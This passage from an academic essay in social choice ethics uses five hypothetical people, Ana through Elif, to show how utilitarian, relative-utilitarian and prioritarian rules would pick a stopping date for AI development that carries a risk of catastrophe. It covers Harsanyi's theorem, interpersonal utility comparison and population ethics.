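Ana, Ben and Carla all prefer 40 years to 30, but together they lose only 0.39 from the earlier date, while David and Elif gain 0.56. The utilitarian rule thus depends on how strong people's preferences are as well as what they prefer, and in this example that strength enters through v.

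Elif's influence shows this most clearly. Her ideal date is zero whether her v is 10, 13 or 28. If her v were 10, the best date for the group would be 36 years. If it were 28, the group's mean v would be 10 and society should not start at all. A v of 28 means accepting at most a 2.4% risk for a doubling of consumption, compared with Elif's actual limit of 5.1%. In a group of fourteen, one person with a limit of 1% (a v of about 69) would be enough to rule out AI development if the other thirteen had the average v of Ana, Ben, Carla and David.

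The total is also fairly flat around its peak. Moving from 30 years to 40 lowers it by about as much as an extra 0.5% chance of catastrophe would, and moving from 30 to 20 lowers it only slightly more. A utilitarian who is unsure of the mean of v can therefore be wrong by ten years with only a small loss to the group, though Ana or Elif loses much more.

These results depend on the weights. Equal weights mean that a doubling of consumption counts the same whoever enjoys it, which is an assumption about how to compare people. With unequal weights, the formula uses a weighted mean of v. If Elif counts twice, the best date is 20 years, and if Ana counts twice, it is about 37. Suitable weights can justify any date from zero to just under 70 years, and the Pareto principle already rules out later dates, so the theorem alone hardly narrows the choice for this one decision. It does require consistency,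 so a society that gives Elif double weight when it sets the pace of AI must do the same in every other decision about risk.

Some versions of the theorem add a condition that makes the weights equal. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, require that society's ranking stay the same if two people swap utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from a different axiom.

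### The impartial observer

Harsanyi first sketched another argument for utilitarianism in 1953. Here, an observer must choose a stopping date for the five without knowing which of them they will be. They have a one-in-five chance of living each person's life with that person's preferences. If the observer obeys the expected-utility axioms, they will choose the date with the highest average of the five expected utilities. The average is 7.41 at 30 years, 7.37 at 40 years and 7 if AI never starts, so the observer also chooses 30 years.

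In the imaginary-observer argument, equal weights follow from equal probabilities. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's view that they follow "without any additional ethical postulates". The aggregation theorem needs no imaginary observer, but it does not determine the weights. Harsanyi thought the theorem was less informative about morality than the observer argument, but he called the theorem's assumptions "almost trivial".

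The observer argument requires much more. The observer has to judge whether it is better to be Ana at one date or Elif at another, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone has enough empathy to do this for every pair of people. They also ask who is judging once the observer has set aside all personal preferences. The philosopher John Rawls objected that people who know nothing about their position have no basis for giving each position the same chance, and should protect themselves against the worst one.

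Another difficulty is that observers could have different attitudes to risk. A very cautious observer might put extra weight on the possibility of being Ana, whose utility is lowest at every date. Equal probabilities alone do not determine which observer should speak for society.

### Fair chances

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond criticized the condition that society must obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose that under one policy, a coin toss decides whether Ana or Elif receives a benefit worth one unit of utility, and under another, Ana always receives it. Total utility is 1 in every case, so a utilitarian is indifferent between the policies. Diamond preferred the coin toss because he said it gives both people a "fair shake".

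Rejecting expected utility for society is not enough to accommodate this preference. Suppose society cares equally about Ana and Elif, and so is indifferent to which of them gets the benefit. The two policies then have equally good results however the coin lands. Society must still be indifferent between them if it accepts a condition much weaker than expected utility, that policies with equally good results in every case are equally good. Diamond has to reject that condition too. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, in *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*, also derive Harsanyi's conclusion without assuming expected utility for society. They use a single ranking to compare prospects both within and between lives.

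Harsanyi first replied that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that this begs the question of what those standards are. Harsanyi's better reply was that Ana and Elif already had equal chances in what he called the "great lottery of life", before anyone knew who they would be. But a chance of having been somebody else may be little comfort to Elif, and Mongin and Pivato note that society need not treat lotteries over identities like lotteries over outcomes.

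Another reply keeps the axioms and describes the outcomes more fully. If being denied a fair chance is itself bad for Elif, then the policy that always favours Ana has a total below 1, and a utilitarian will also prefer the coin toss. *Harsanyi's trick* notes that the philosopher John Broome, unlike Harsanyi, allows a person's good to include things like having their rights respected. *Fairness and risk attitudes*, a 2023 article, finds some truth in this reply but cautions that it is not obvious how to redescribe the outcomes without creating contradictions.

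The objection has little force for the choice of a stopping date, because Diamond's example involves a benefit that only one person can have, while a date can lie anywhere between the extremes. If society tossed a coin between Elif's ideal of never starting and Ana's ideal of 70 years, Ana's expected utility would be 3.98 and Elif's 11.47. Choosing 30 years for certain would give them 4.44 and 11.85, and Ben, Carla and David also prefer it to the coin toss. Fair chances could still matter in deciding who receives the gains from AI if there are not enough for everyone.

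### Whether the sum measures well-being

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted that the theorem is valid but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. If Carla is indifferent between an outcome for certain and an even chance of a better or a worse one, her utility for that outcome is halfway between her utilities for the other two. She might still feel that the step up to the better outcome is much smaller than the step down to the worse one. The square or the cube of her utility would rank outcomes in the same order, and the axioms don't identify any of these scales as the measure of her well-being.

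This matters for the five people because surveys would estimate v from the risks people accept. Elif's v of 13 could mean that her life is very good, that extra consumption adds little to it, or that she dislikes gambling. A utilitarian has reason to give her high v extra influence in the first two cases, but perhaps not in the third.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was disguising a utilitarian policy with different words. Anyone who accepts the conditions will make the same choices as someone who adds up expected utilities, whatever they call the quantities they add. Harsanyi's theorem supports him on this point, since it implies that a planner who adds up the expected value of anything other than the utilities that represent people's choices will sometimes overrule everybody. For example, suppose a planner thinks that true well-being is the square root of utility and maximises its expected total.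 In a society of only Ana, Ben, Carla and David, this planner would never start AI, although all four would rather have 20 years of it than none.

Sen could answer that this is a reason to doubt the Pareto condition. The theorem shows that a society cannot keep both that condition and the square-root planner, but it doesn't settle whether to give up the condition or the separate measure of well-being.

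Blackorby and colleagues state the missing assumption, which they call the Bernoulli hypothesis, that the value of a gamble to a person is the expected value of their well-being. Utilitarianism follows from this assumption and a few other conditions, including that identities don't matter. No rule satisfies all the conditions if it must also work for people who obey the expected-utility axioms but not the Bernoulli hypothesis. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also add assumptions that give the sum a utilitarian meaning, and they describe Harsanyi's argument as incomplete but not flawed.

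Broome begins his defence by restating the theorem in terms of what is good for people, instead of what they prefer. He then supports the Bernoulli hypothesis in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992) by extending Harsanyi's reasoning from different people to different times. Nebel explains in a comment on the theorem that Broome also thinks we decide the size of each benefit partly by judging whose benefit counts for more.

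Greaves goes further and argues that Harsanyi did not miss any precise quantity, because "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before the 1940s. Expected utility theory offered one way to define it. On this view, the dispute is largely about words. This is a good defence of calling Harsanyi's rule utilitarian, but it is not a reason for society to adopt equal weights. Anyone who thinks that Elif is merely averse to gambling can accept the theorem and give her a smaller weight.

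### People who would never be born

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. This causes no difficulty for the five, who are already alive and whose lives a catastrophe would shorten. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. This may be one reason people think a 20% chance of losing all five is worse than the certain loss of one, which leaves four survivors who can have children.

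The Pareto condition compares how well each person does under two policies, which is impossible for someone who exists under only one of them. Blackorby and colleagues therefore apply the conditions about individual prospects only when the same people are alive in every state of the world. They again obtain the utilitarian sum in these cases, but they need another axiom to extend the result beyond them.

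They illustrate it with two people and two possible states. The first person is alive in both, with utilities of 10 and 20. The second is alive only in the first state, with a utility of 12, so it makes no sense to calculate the second person's expected utility. Under the new axiom, there is a fixed level of lifetime utility, called the critical level, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. We can then add a life at the critical level to the second state and compare the two prospects in the usual way.

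The result is critical-level utilitarianism, which belongs to a family of rules that Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, had introduced earlier. For each possible state, society adds up

lifetime utility − α

over everyone who ever lives in that state. It then weights these totals by the probabilities of the states. Here α is the critical level, and a lifetime utility of zero means a life that is no better or worse for the person than a life without any experiences. Blackorby and colleagues require α to be at least zero, so that adding a miserable life never counts as an improvement. They leave its exact value open.

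If the critical level α is zero, every life worth living adds value, and extinction loses the whole value of all future lives. A higher α reduces that loss. If future people would live exactly at α, their absence would be no loss, and if they would live below it, preventing their lives would count in favour of extinction.

Jones's planner adds up the utilities of everyone who will ever live, which amounts to a critical level of zero. In one example, the same number of people are born each year, future utility is not discounted, and AI doubles the length of every life. The planner then accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%. If we set the critical level α at half of today's lifetime utility, the limit rises to 67%, because a life today counts for half its utility and a doubled life counts for three times as much as a life today.

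*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's theorem to changing populations without assuming expected utility theory, and derives a family of rules that includes adding up everyone's utility. There are many other ways to extend the theorem, and Bossert, Cato and Kamaga observe in *Population ethics with thresholds* that these can lead to very different policies. They also question whether a rule must rank every pair of populations. If a rule can leave some pairs unranked, a society could agree on the best date for the people now alive and still have no answer once it also counts those who might be born later.

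## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

The utilitarian date of 30 years assumes that a doubling of consumption is worth as much to Elif as it is to Ana. Their choices between gambles provide no evidence for or against this assumption. Under the different assumptions considered here about how people's utilities compare, the date for the same five people ranges from 26 to 45 years.

### What gambles leave open

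Suppose Elif's utility is 0 if she dies in a catastrophe, 13 at today's consumption and 13.69 if her consumption doubles. She is indifferent between today's consumption and a gamble that doubles it but carries about a 5% risk of catastrophe. If we multiply all three utilities by 10 and add 50, they become 50, 180 and 186.9, but her choice between these or any other gambles stays the same. Her choices therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of her utility scale, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

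The zero makes no difference to a utilitarian's choice, but multiplying Elif's utility by 10 has the same effect as counting her ten times.

Elif's v measures the value of her life relative to her own consumption, and Ana's v does the same for Ana. Both women may gain equally from a doubling of consumption, with Elif's life worth more than four times as much as Ana's. Or their lives may be worth the same, with Elif gaining less than a quarter as much as Ana from the doubling. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so a longer survey about gambles would not show which is correct.

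### Robbins's objection and the replies

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that scientific evidence can't show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about which of two goods person A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than person B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, since A and B may each claim to be more satisfied. Robbins wrote that testing their blood wouldn't help either, because it would measure their blood rather than their satisfaction.

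Robbins was criticising economists who claimed to have proved that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many. He accepted that each extra pound adds less to one person's satisfaction, but not that this allows a comparison between two people. Robbins argued that democracies assume people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, but science could not refute someone who insisted that members of his own caste felt ten times as much as others.

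Robbins still supported treating people equally. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Mises Wire quotes the same comment, in which he described himself as a "provisional utilitarian" in politics and found it "morally revolting" not to treat people as if they were equal. He argued that equality is an ethical choice and that economists should not present it as a finding.

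Harsanyi replied that nobody who makes decisions for a society can avoid the comparison. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) quotes him as saying that a rational person must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". For example, a utilitarian society that stops AI after 20 years is using weights that make the average v equal to 8, whether or not it has discussed them. Harsanyi is right, but his argument shows only that a society must use some weights, which Robbins could accept.

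Harsanyi also hoped to find a factual basis for comparing people's utilities. He suggested that people would turn out to share one underlying preference if we allowed for all the differences in their traits and circumstances. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call this shared preference a "Holy Grail" and leave it to the reader to decide whether it would bring agreement.

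A more recent lecture, *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), blames the influence of the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s who wanted to accept only statements that observation could check. It calls the use of their ideas in welfare economics "unreflective, and harmful". Their influence may explain why economists found Robbins persuasive, but it does not provide the missing evidence.

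The philosopher Christian List accepts that the evidence is insufficient but denies that this makes comparison impossible. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), he considers the hypothesis that one person feels everything a thousand times as strongly as another. Evidence about their choices can't rule this out, and neither can evidence from their faces or brains unless we assume that the same signs mean the same feelings in everyone. List compares this to translation. Willard Quine argued that a speaker's behaviour is always compatible with several translations of their words, yet people translate successfully because they share conventions. List suggests that we could settle on a scale for utility either by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable or by deciding on ethical grounds that certain situations count equally for everyone.

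### Which rules need which comparisons

Rules differ in which comparisons between people they require. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats principles of social choice as limits on the information that a rule may use. Majority voting uses only each person's ranking of the options. The utilitarian rule requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but not determining which of them is better off. A rule that always helps the worst-off person requires identifying that person, but not measuring how large anyone's gain is. Prioritarian rules generally require both kinds of comparison, while the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over a fixed starting point, needs no common unit.

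The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on individual rankings can satisfy four conditions when there are at least three options. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of preferences, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Knowing the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if we cannot compare it between people. List shows that rules satisfying all four conditions do exist once we can compare people's utility levels, their gains and losses, or their positions relative to a shared zero.

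Inexact comparisons can still be useful. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only the extremes of full comparability and none. Suppose the five people agree only that nobody's unit should count more than twice as much as anyone else's. The best date could then lie anywhere from 20 to 39 years, so they could reject every date outside that range but would still have to choose one within it.

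### Three scales for the five people

On the first scale, which gives the 30-year date, the same proportional rise in consumption counts equally for everyone. On the second, being alive at today's consumption counts equally for everyone, so we divide each person's utility by their v. On the third, the difference in utility between dying in a catastrophe and surviving a 70-year programme is set to one for each person. Since 70 years of growth adds 7 to utility, we divide by v + 7. On every scale, the best date is 100 years minus ten times the weighted average of v.

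| What counts equally | Weight | Average v | Best date | Risk of catastrophe | Ana's share of the weight | Elif's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proportional rise in consumption | 1 | 7.00 | 30 years | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| Being alive today | 1/v | 5.54 | 44.6 years | 36% | 37% | 9% |
| The range from catastrophe to surviving 70 years of AI | 1/(v + 7) | 6.27 | 37 years | 31% | 27% | 13% |

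The first scale favours David and Elif, who want less AI development than the others. The second favours Ana and Ben, and the third gives a result close to Carla's ideal of 40 years.

The second scale sounds the most egalitarian because it gives every life the same value today, but it reduces the influence of the people who care most about survival. On the first scale, Elif's death is more than four times as bad as Ana's, which many people would reject. Elif has a high v because she would give up a lot of consumption to stay alive. If her life can't count for more than Ana's, we can fit her choices only by assuming that consumption matters little to her.

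The choice of scale changes how 44.6 years of AI compares with none. On the first scale, Ana gains 1.78 and Elif loses 1.82, so the gain and loss almost cancel out. On the second, we divide Ana's gain by 3 and Elif's loss by 13, so Ana gains 0.59 and Elif loses only 0.14.

The scales also treat extreme preferences very differently. If Elif cared only about survival, her v would be infinite. Society would then never start AI on the first scale, stop after 39 years on the second, and stop after 17 on the third. The second scale has the opposite weakness, since people with a very low v can dominate it. If Ana's v were 0.3, meaning she would accept a 70% risk of catastrophe for a doubling of consumption, society would stop after 87 years on that scale.

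Money could also serve as a common unit, but it would give more influence to people who can pay more.

### Relative utilitarianism

The third scale is an example of relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's utility to 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adds up the utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* by weakening Arrow's conditions, mainly so that society's ranking can respond to how strongly people feel.

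*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* retells an example by Pearce that shows why Arrow's independence condition prevents us from putting different people's utilities on one scale. Four kindergarten children prefer option x to option y because x gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we look only at how the children rank x and y, x wins by four to one. To see how little the extra toy matters, we have to compare it with something else, such as each child's own death, but Arrow's condition rules out using that comparison.

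Dhillon and Mertens assume that individuals and society obey expected utility theory. In d’Aspremont and Gevers's restatement, the other conditions are as follows:

1. Society obeys the same Pareto condition as in Harsanyi's theorem.
2. Changing the zero or unit of a person's utility makes no difference.
3. Swapping two people's preferences makes no difference.
4. Preferences about an outside option don't matter if it is redundant, which means that some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everyone.
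5. Suppose society ranks x at least as high as y when one person is indifferent between all options. It still does so if that person forms preferences about other options but remains indifferent between x and y.
6. A technical continuity condition rules out certain sudden jumps in society's ranking.

The fourth condition replaces Arrow's independence condition, which treats every third option as irrelevant to the comparison of two others. Dhillon and Mertens ignore a third option only if it adds nothing to the range of possible results.

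Börgers and Choo give a simpler derivation of relative utilitarianism, based on how society trades off two people's chances of getting their best option instead of their worst. They keep the Pareto principle and equal treatment. They also require that this trade-off depend only on the two people's preferences, and that it stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. These conditions rule out giving Elif extra weight because she is in a minority, or less weight because others think her too cautious. Börgers and Choo show that a planner whose choices satisfy the conditions must be a relative utilitarian, but they don't claim that a society ought to accept them.

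### How the list of options changes the scale

A person's worst and best options depend on which options we consider. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives two versions of relative utilitarianism. One measures each person's range over the menu, which is the set of options society can actually choose. The other measures it over every possible option, available or not. The first version satisfies Arrow's independence condition, but its ranking of two options can change when the menu changes. The second keeps that ranking fixed when the menu changes but violates Arrow's condition.

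For the five people, the menu might contain every stopping date from 0 to 70 years. Elif's best date is then 0 and her worst is 70, while Ana's best is 70 and her worst is 0. The sum of the five rescaled expected utilities is highest at 34 years.

A scale based on variance uses the whole menu instead of its two extremes. We divide each person's expected utility by its standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utility has the same variance. With one option for each year, the best date is year 35. The table shows how changing the menu affects both scales.

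| Menu | Best date, equal ranges | Best date, equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping dates from 0 to 70 years | 34 years | 35 years |
| Stopping dates from 0 to 40 years | 26 years | 26 years |
| Stopping dates from 0 to 70 years, plus certain catastrophe | 40 years | 38 years |

Removing the dates after 40 years moves the best date by eight or nine years, even though neither scale selected any of them. The change is due to David, who is almost indifferent between the remaining dates because his expected utility varies only between 8.00 and 8.19 over the first 40 years. Equalising the ranges magnifies this small difference until one unit of his utility counts nine times as much as one of Ana's, which moves the result towards his ideal of 20 years.

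The last row illustrates Arrow's objection, which d'Aspremont and Gevers report, that adding an option everyone considers the worst can change which option ranks first. Here, adding certain catastrophe delays the best date by about six years on the range scale. The date moves less on the variance scale, but listing several nearly identical options is a problem for that scale because it changes everyone's variance, while leaving their ranges almost the same.

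D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that Arrow's objection is much weaker if the worst imaginable outcome is always included. The death of everyone could be that outcome for AI, and the third scale already uses it. There is no equally obvious best outcome. If we set the top of the range at surviving a 200-year programme instead of a 70-year one, the best date falls from 37 to 34 years. The date approaches the 30 years of the first scale as the programme gets longer, and the 44.6 years of the second as the programme gets shorter. Log utility has no upper limit, so any top we choose is arbitrary. If relative risk aversion is 2, utility has a ceiling, which would be a more natural top for the range.

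### A measure of well-being or a fair procedure

The philosopher Daniel Hausman used the 0-to-1 scale to attack the theory that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he argued that this theory allows only one way of comparing people, which is to treat everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. He considered such comparisons unfair and therefore rejected the theory. In a critical note with the same title, Weintraub denied that the 0-to-1 scale is the only way to compare preferences. She added that if unacceptable comparisons were enough to refute a theory of well-being, other plausible theories would fail too.

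Weintraub may be right about the theory of well-being, but Hausman's doubts about the scale itself are hard to answer. The scale is an implausible measure of how much is at stake for David and Elif. With dates from 0 to 40 years, it gives the same weight to the difference between each person's best and worst dates. Yet David would give up only about 2% of his chance of survival to get his best date instead of his worst, while Elif would give up about 12% of hers.

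Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the scale on other grounds. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by the change in the probability of that person's best outcome that would matter just as much to the person. They then require society to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite and equally strong preferences and everyone else is indifferent. Added to Harsanyi's conditions, this requirement gives relative utilitarianism when people's preferences are sufficiently different. They acknowledge that other measures of strength would fit the same choices. They regard theirs as an ethical decision to treat people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not, and cite Robbins in support.

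On this view, giving people equal ranges is like giving them equal votes, which does not imply that they all have the same amount at stake. This is a better defence, but it gives up the claim that 37 years would produce the most well-being. It also makes the choice of options part of the procedure. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* makes a related criticism of letting the planner decide which options are relevant, since a planner who can pick them freely could justify almost any decision. The five would therefore need to agree on the worst and best outcomes before anyone knew which date that choice would produce.

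With those outcomes fixed, the third scale also limits what people can achieve by exaggerating. On the first scale, Elif could prevent AI development altogether by claiming a v of 28 or more. On the third, even an infinite v would bring the date down only to 17 years. Ana could delay the date to at most 51 years on the third scale by claiming a v of zero, although the same claim would delay it only to 36 years on the first.

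## Giving priority to the worse off

A utilitarian would let Ana's expected utility fall from 4.44 to 4 if this raised Elif's from 11.85 to 12.30, although Elif already has much more. Prioritarians object because they think a benefit matters more if the person who gets it is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished this view from a belief in equality in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995). He discusses a parent who can either help the worse-off of two children or give the other a greater benefit. An egalitarian would favour the worse-off child to narrow the gap between the children. A prioritarian would do so because that child's life is going badly, and would care just as much if there were no luckier sibling.

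If inequality is bad in itself, making the better off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gains. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and it does not apply to the priority view. A prioritarian sees nothing good in the death of all five people, even though it would end every inequality between them.

As a formula, prioritarianism ranks outcomes by

φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ),

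where each u is one person's utility and φ is a function that always rises but becomes flatter as u increases. The examples here mostly use the square root. At today's consumption, a small gain in utility then counts about twice as much for Ana, whose utility is 3, as for Elif, whose utility is 13.

### Before or after the risk

When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian has to decide what to transform. The ex ante version calculates each person's expected utility, takes the square root, and adds up the results. The ex post version takes the square root of each person's utility in every possible outcome, adds these up, and then calculates the expected value of the total. For a stopping date T, the two quantities are

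ex ante: Σ √[exp(−δT) · (vᵢ + gT)]

ex post: exp(−δT) · Σ √(vᵢ + gT).

Under the ex ante version, the best time to halt AI development is after 35 years. Ana, Ben and Carla have the lowest expected utilities if the halt comes then, and all three want development to continue past the utilitarian optimum of 30 years, so giving them more weight delays the halt.

Under the ex post version, the best choice is never to start AI. Taking the square root of utility halves small percentage gains, so a 2% rise in utility raises its square root by only 1%. Death still reduces the square root to zero, so the loss in a catastrophe remains 100%. In the first year, AI would raise the sum of the five square roots by about 0.8%, which doesn't justify a 1% risk of losing all of it.

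Stronger priority for the worse off moves the ex ante date further. If we replace the square root with the logarithm, we get the Nash rule, which multiplies the five expected utilities together. The best date is then 39 years. The extreme case is maximin, which depends only on the lowest expected utility. Ana's is the lowest at every date, so society chooses the date she prefers.

| Rule | Best date | Risk of catastrophe | Ana's expected utility | Elif's expected utility |
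|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post, square root | 0 years | 0% | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| Utilitarian | 30 years | 26% | 4.44 | 11.85 |
| Ex ante, square root | 35 years | 30% | 4.58 | 11.63 |
| Ex ante, logarithm (Nash) | 39 years | 32% | 4.67 | 11.44 |
| Ex ante maximin | 70 years | 50% | 4.97 | 9.93 |

Compared with the Nash date, maximin lowers Elif's expected utility by 1.5 to raise Ana's by 0.3. The logarithm has no workable ex post version here because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any risk of death would outweigh every possible gain.

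### Who counts as worse off

These results depend on where we set the zero of utility, which makes no difference to a utilitarian. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, point out that prioritarian rules therefore need more precise measurements of utility. So far we have given death a utility of zero, as if the years people have already lived counted for nothing. Suppose we add 10 to everyone's utility in every outcome, including death, to represent the life they have had. The utilitarian date is still 30 years, but the ex ante square-root date falls from 35 to 32 years and the ex post date rises from 0 to 19. The ex post result against starting AI therefore depends on treating everyone who dies in a catastrophe as if their lives had contained nothing good.

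The choice of unit also matters because it determines who is worse off. Ana and Elif consume the same amount, and Ana counts as worse off only because this scale gives a proportional rise in consumption the same value for everyone. If the scale instead gives being alive today the same value for everyone, all five people start out equal, and Elif becomes the worst off once AI development begins. Giving priority to the worse off with the square root then makes the halt earlier, at 42 years rather than the utilitarian 44.6. The change of unit also moves the maximin date from 70 years to zero, but the Nash date stays at 39 years because multiplying one person's utility by a constant multiplies the whole product by the same constant.

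A prioritarian therefore has to defend a particular scale before deciding whether priority favours a longer or a shorter programme. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy shows that one can define the priority view through risk, without measuring well-being. He defends the principle that benefits to the worse off matter more, but concludes that the priority view itself fails.

### How much each person's survival counts

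Adler and colleagues examine how much society should value a small reduction in one person's risk of death. Here u is the person's utility if they survive, p is their chance of surviving, and death again has a utility of zero. The table gives the value of the reduction under each rule and compares Elif with Ana when both have the same chance of survival.

| Rule | Value of a small cut in risk | Value for Elif divided by value for Ana |
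|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u | 4.3 |
| Ex post, square root | √u | 2.1 |
| Ex ante, square root | ½ · √(u/p) | 2.1 |
| Ex ante, logarithm | 1/p | 1 |
| Ex ante, φ(u) = −1/u | 1/(p² · u) | 0.23 |

Someone with a better life loses more by dying, but a prioritarian gives less weight to each unit of that loss. If the prioritarian applies a logarithm to well-being, these two effects cancel out exactly, so the ex ante rule values everyone's safety equally if they face the same risk. With a function that flattens out faster, saving Ana, who is worse off, matters more than saving Elif. Adler and colleagues apply this reasoning to wealth. A utilitarian always puts a higher value on protecting the richer of two people who face the same risk, while an ex ante prioritarian may value both equally or favour the poorer one.

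The ex ante rule also favours people who are already in danger. The same cut in risk is worth more for someone with a 50% chance of survival than for someone who is almost certain to survive: 1.4 times as much with the square root, and twice as much with the logarithm. Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians value the two cuts equally. The difference could matter for arguments like Bostrom's, in which the main benefit of AI is longer life. If only the future counts, old and sick people are among the worst off, and ex ante priority strengthens the case for an early launch. But if we count whole lives, the young have priority, because an 80-year-old has already had far more life than a 20-year-old.

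### When everyone wants the same date

If five people all have Carla's v of 6, each wants 40 years of AI development, which would raise their expected utility from 6 to 6.70. The ex ante rule also selects 40 years, whatever function it uses. The ex post rule with the square root selects no development, which leaves everyone worse off in expectation. It therefore violates the Pareto principle even though the five people have the same beliefs, preferences and fate.

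A gentler transformation reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If we raise utility to the power of 0.9 instead of 0.5 (the square root), the ex post date is 30 years. At 0.8 it is 20 years, and at 0.6 or below it is zero.

Supporters of the ex post rule usually argue that expected utilities conceal the inequalities that risk creates. Two people may have equal prospects today, but one will win and the other will lose. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, replies that this argument cannot justify overruling people when the risk creates no inequality. The five identical people will all survive or all die, so the planner has no worse-off person to protect.

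A prioritarian can answer that their concern is how badly off people are in absolute terms, not inequality. Anyone who dies in the catastrophe is very badly off, so on Parfit's view their loss gets extra weight even if everyone else dies too. The ex post rule also has the advantages of making society obey expected utility theory and respecting unanimous preferences whenever the outcomes are certain. This answer is consistent, but it means denying five people a gamble they all want when no one else's interests are at stake.

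The ex ante rule has a different weakness, which Fleurbaey illustrates with climate change. Suppose that either hot regions will suffer and cold regions gain, or the reverse, and that both outcomes distribute well-being much worse than today. If nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected utility may be the same as before. The change is then harmless under the ex ante rule, even though the same rule would rank either outcome below today's distribution once the outcome is known.

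The same could happen with AI if it made some people rich and others poor. Imagine a policy that gives one of two people a utility of 4 and the other 0, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. The alternative gives both people 1.9. The ex ante rule ranks the coin toss higher because each person's expected utility is 2. But however the coin lands, the square roots of the two utilities add up to 2, compared with 2.76 under the alternative, so the coin toss always leads to the worse outcome by the rule's own standard.

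### Fleurbaey's compromise

Fleurbaey proposes a rule that avoids both problems. For each possible outcome, we find the equally distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be as good for society if everyone had it. With the square root, utilities of 4 and 0 are as good as 1 for each person, since the average of 2 and 0 is 1, and 1 squared is 1. Society then chooses the policy with the highest expected value of this equivalent. The coin toss scores 1 and ranks below the certain 1.9. When, within each outcome, everyone has the same utility, the equivalent is that utility, so the five identical people get their 40 years.

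This rule sometimes violates the Pareto principle, for example when two people each slightly prefer the coin toss to a certain 1.9. Fleurbaey argues that such agreement deserves little respect because it depends on ignorance. If the two people knew how the coin would land, one would want the toss and the other would refuse it, and society should then side with the one who would lose. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, this argument gives no reason to overrule people who share the same v, because they would still agree with each other if they knew whether AI development would end in disaster. They would all refuse it if it would and accept it otherwise.

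For the original five people, Fleurbaey's rule with the square root gives 35 years, the same as the ex ante version. The results match because AI raises everyone's utility by the same amount if they survive, and a catastrophe reduces everyone's utility to zero.

Fleurbaey also describes a family of rules that weight people by their rank. These rules respect unanimous preferences whenever a risk cannot change who is better off than whom, which is true of every stopping date in the example. If Ana's utility has a weight of five, Ben's four, Carla's three, David's two and Elif's one, the best stopping date is 45 years.

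The compromise has a serious drawback, which Fleurbaey acknowledges. People whom a decision cannot affect, including the dead, may still change it. Suppose we also count five ancestors who each had a utility of 3. With the square root, the best date for the living falls from 35 years to about 9, because a catastrophe would now create inequality by leaving its victims worse off than their ancestors. Fleurbaey compares this to the idea of sustainability, that later generations should not be worse off than earlier ones. But 26 years is a large change to make because of people who have nothing at stake.

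Leaving the dead out makes the decision depend on when society takes it. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that a rule of Fleurbaey's type can ignore the utilities of the dead without this problem only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form, which restricts how high or low people's utilities may be.

### Equality and shared catastrophe

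If everyone dies together, nobody is left worse off than anyone else, so a concern for equality can make a shared catastrophe look better than the same expected number of separate deaths. This concern can conflict with catastrophe aversion, a preference for less variation in the number of deaths. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved a version of this conflict for independent risks. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of death and another has none, and a policy instead gives each an independent 10% chance. The expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from 0 to 1%, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80% to 81%. Catastrophe aversion would favour leaving all the risk with one person.

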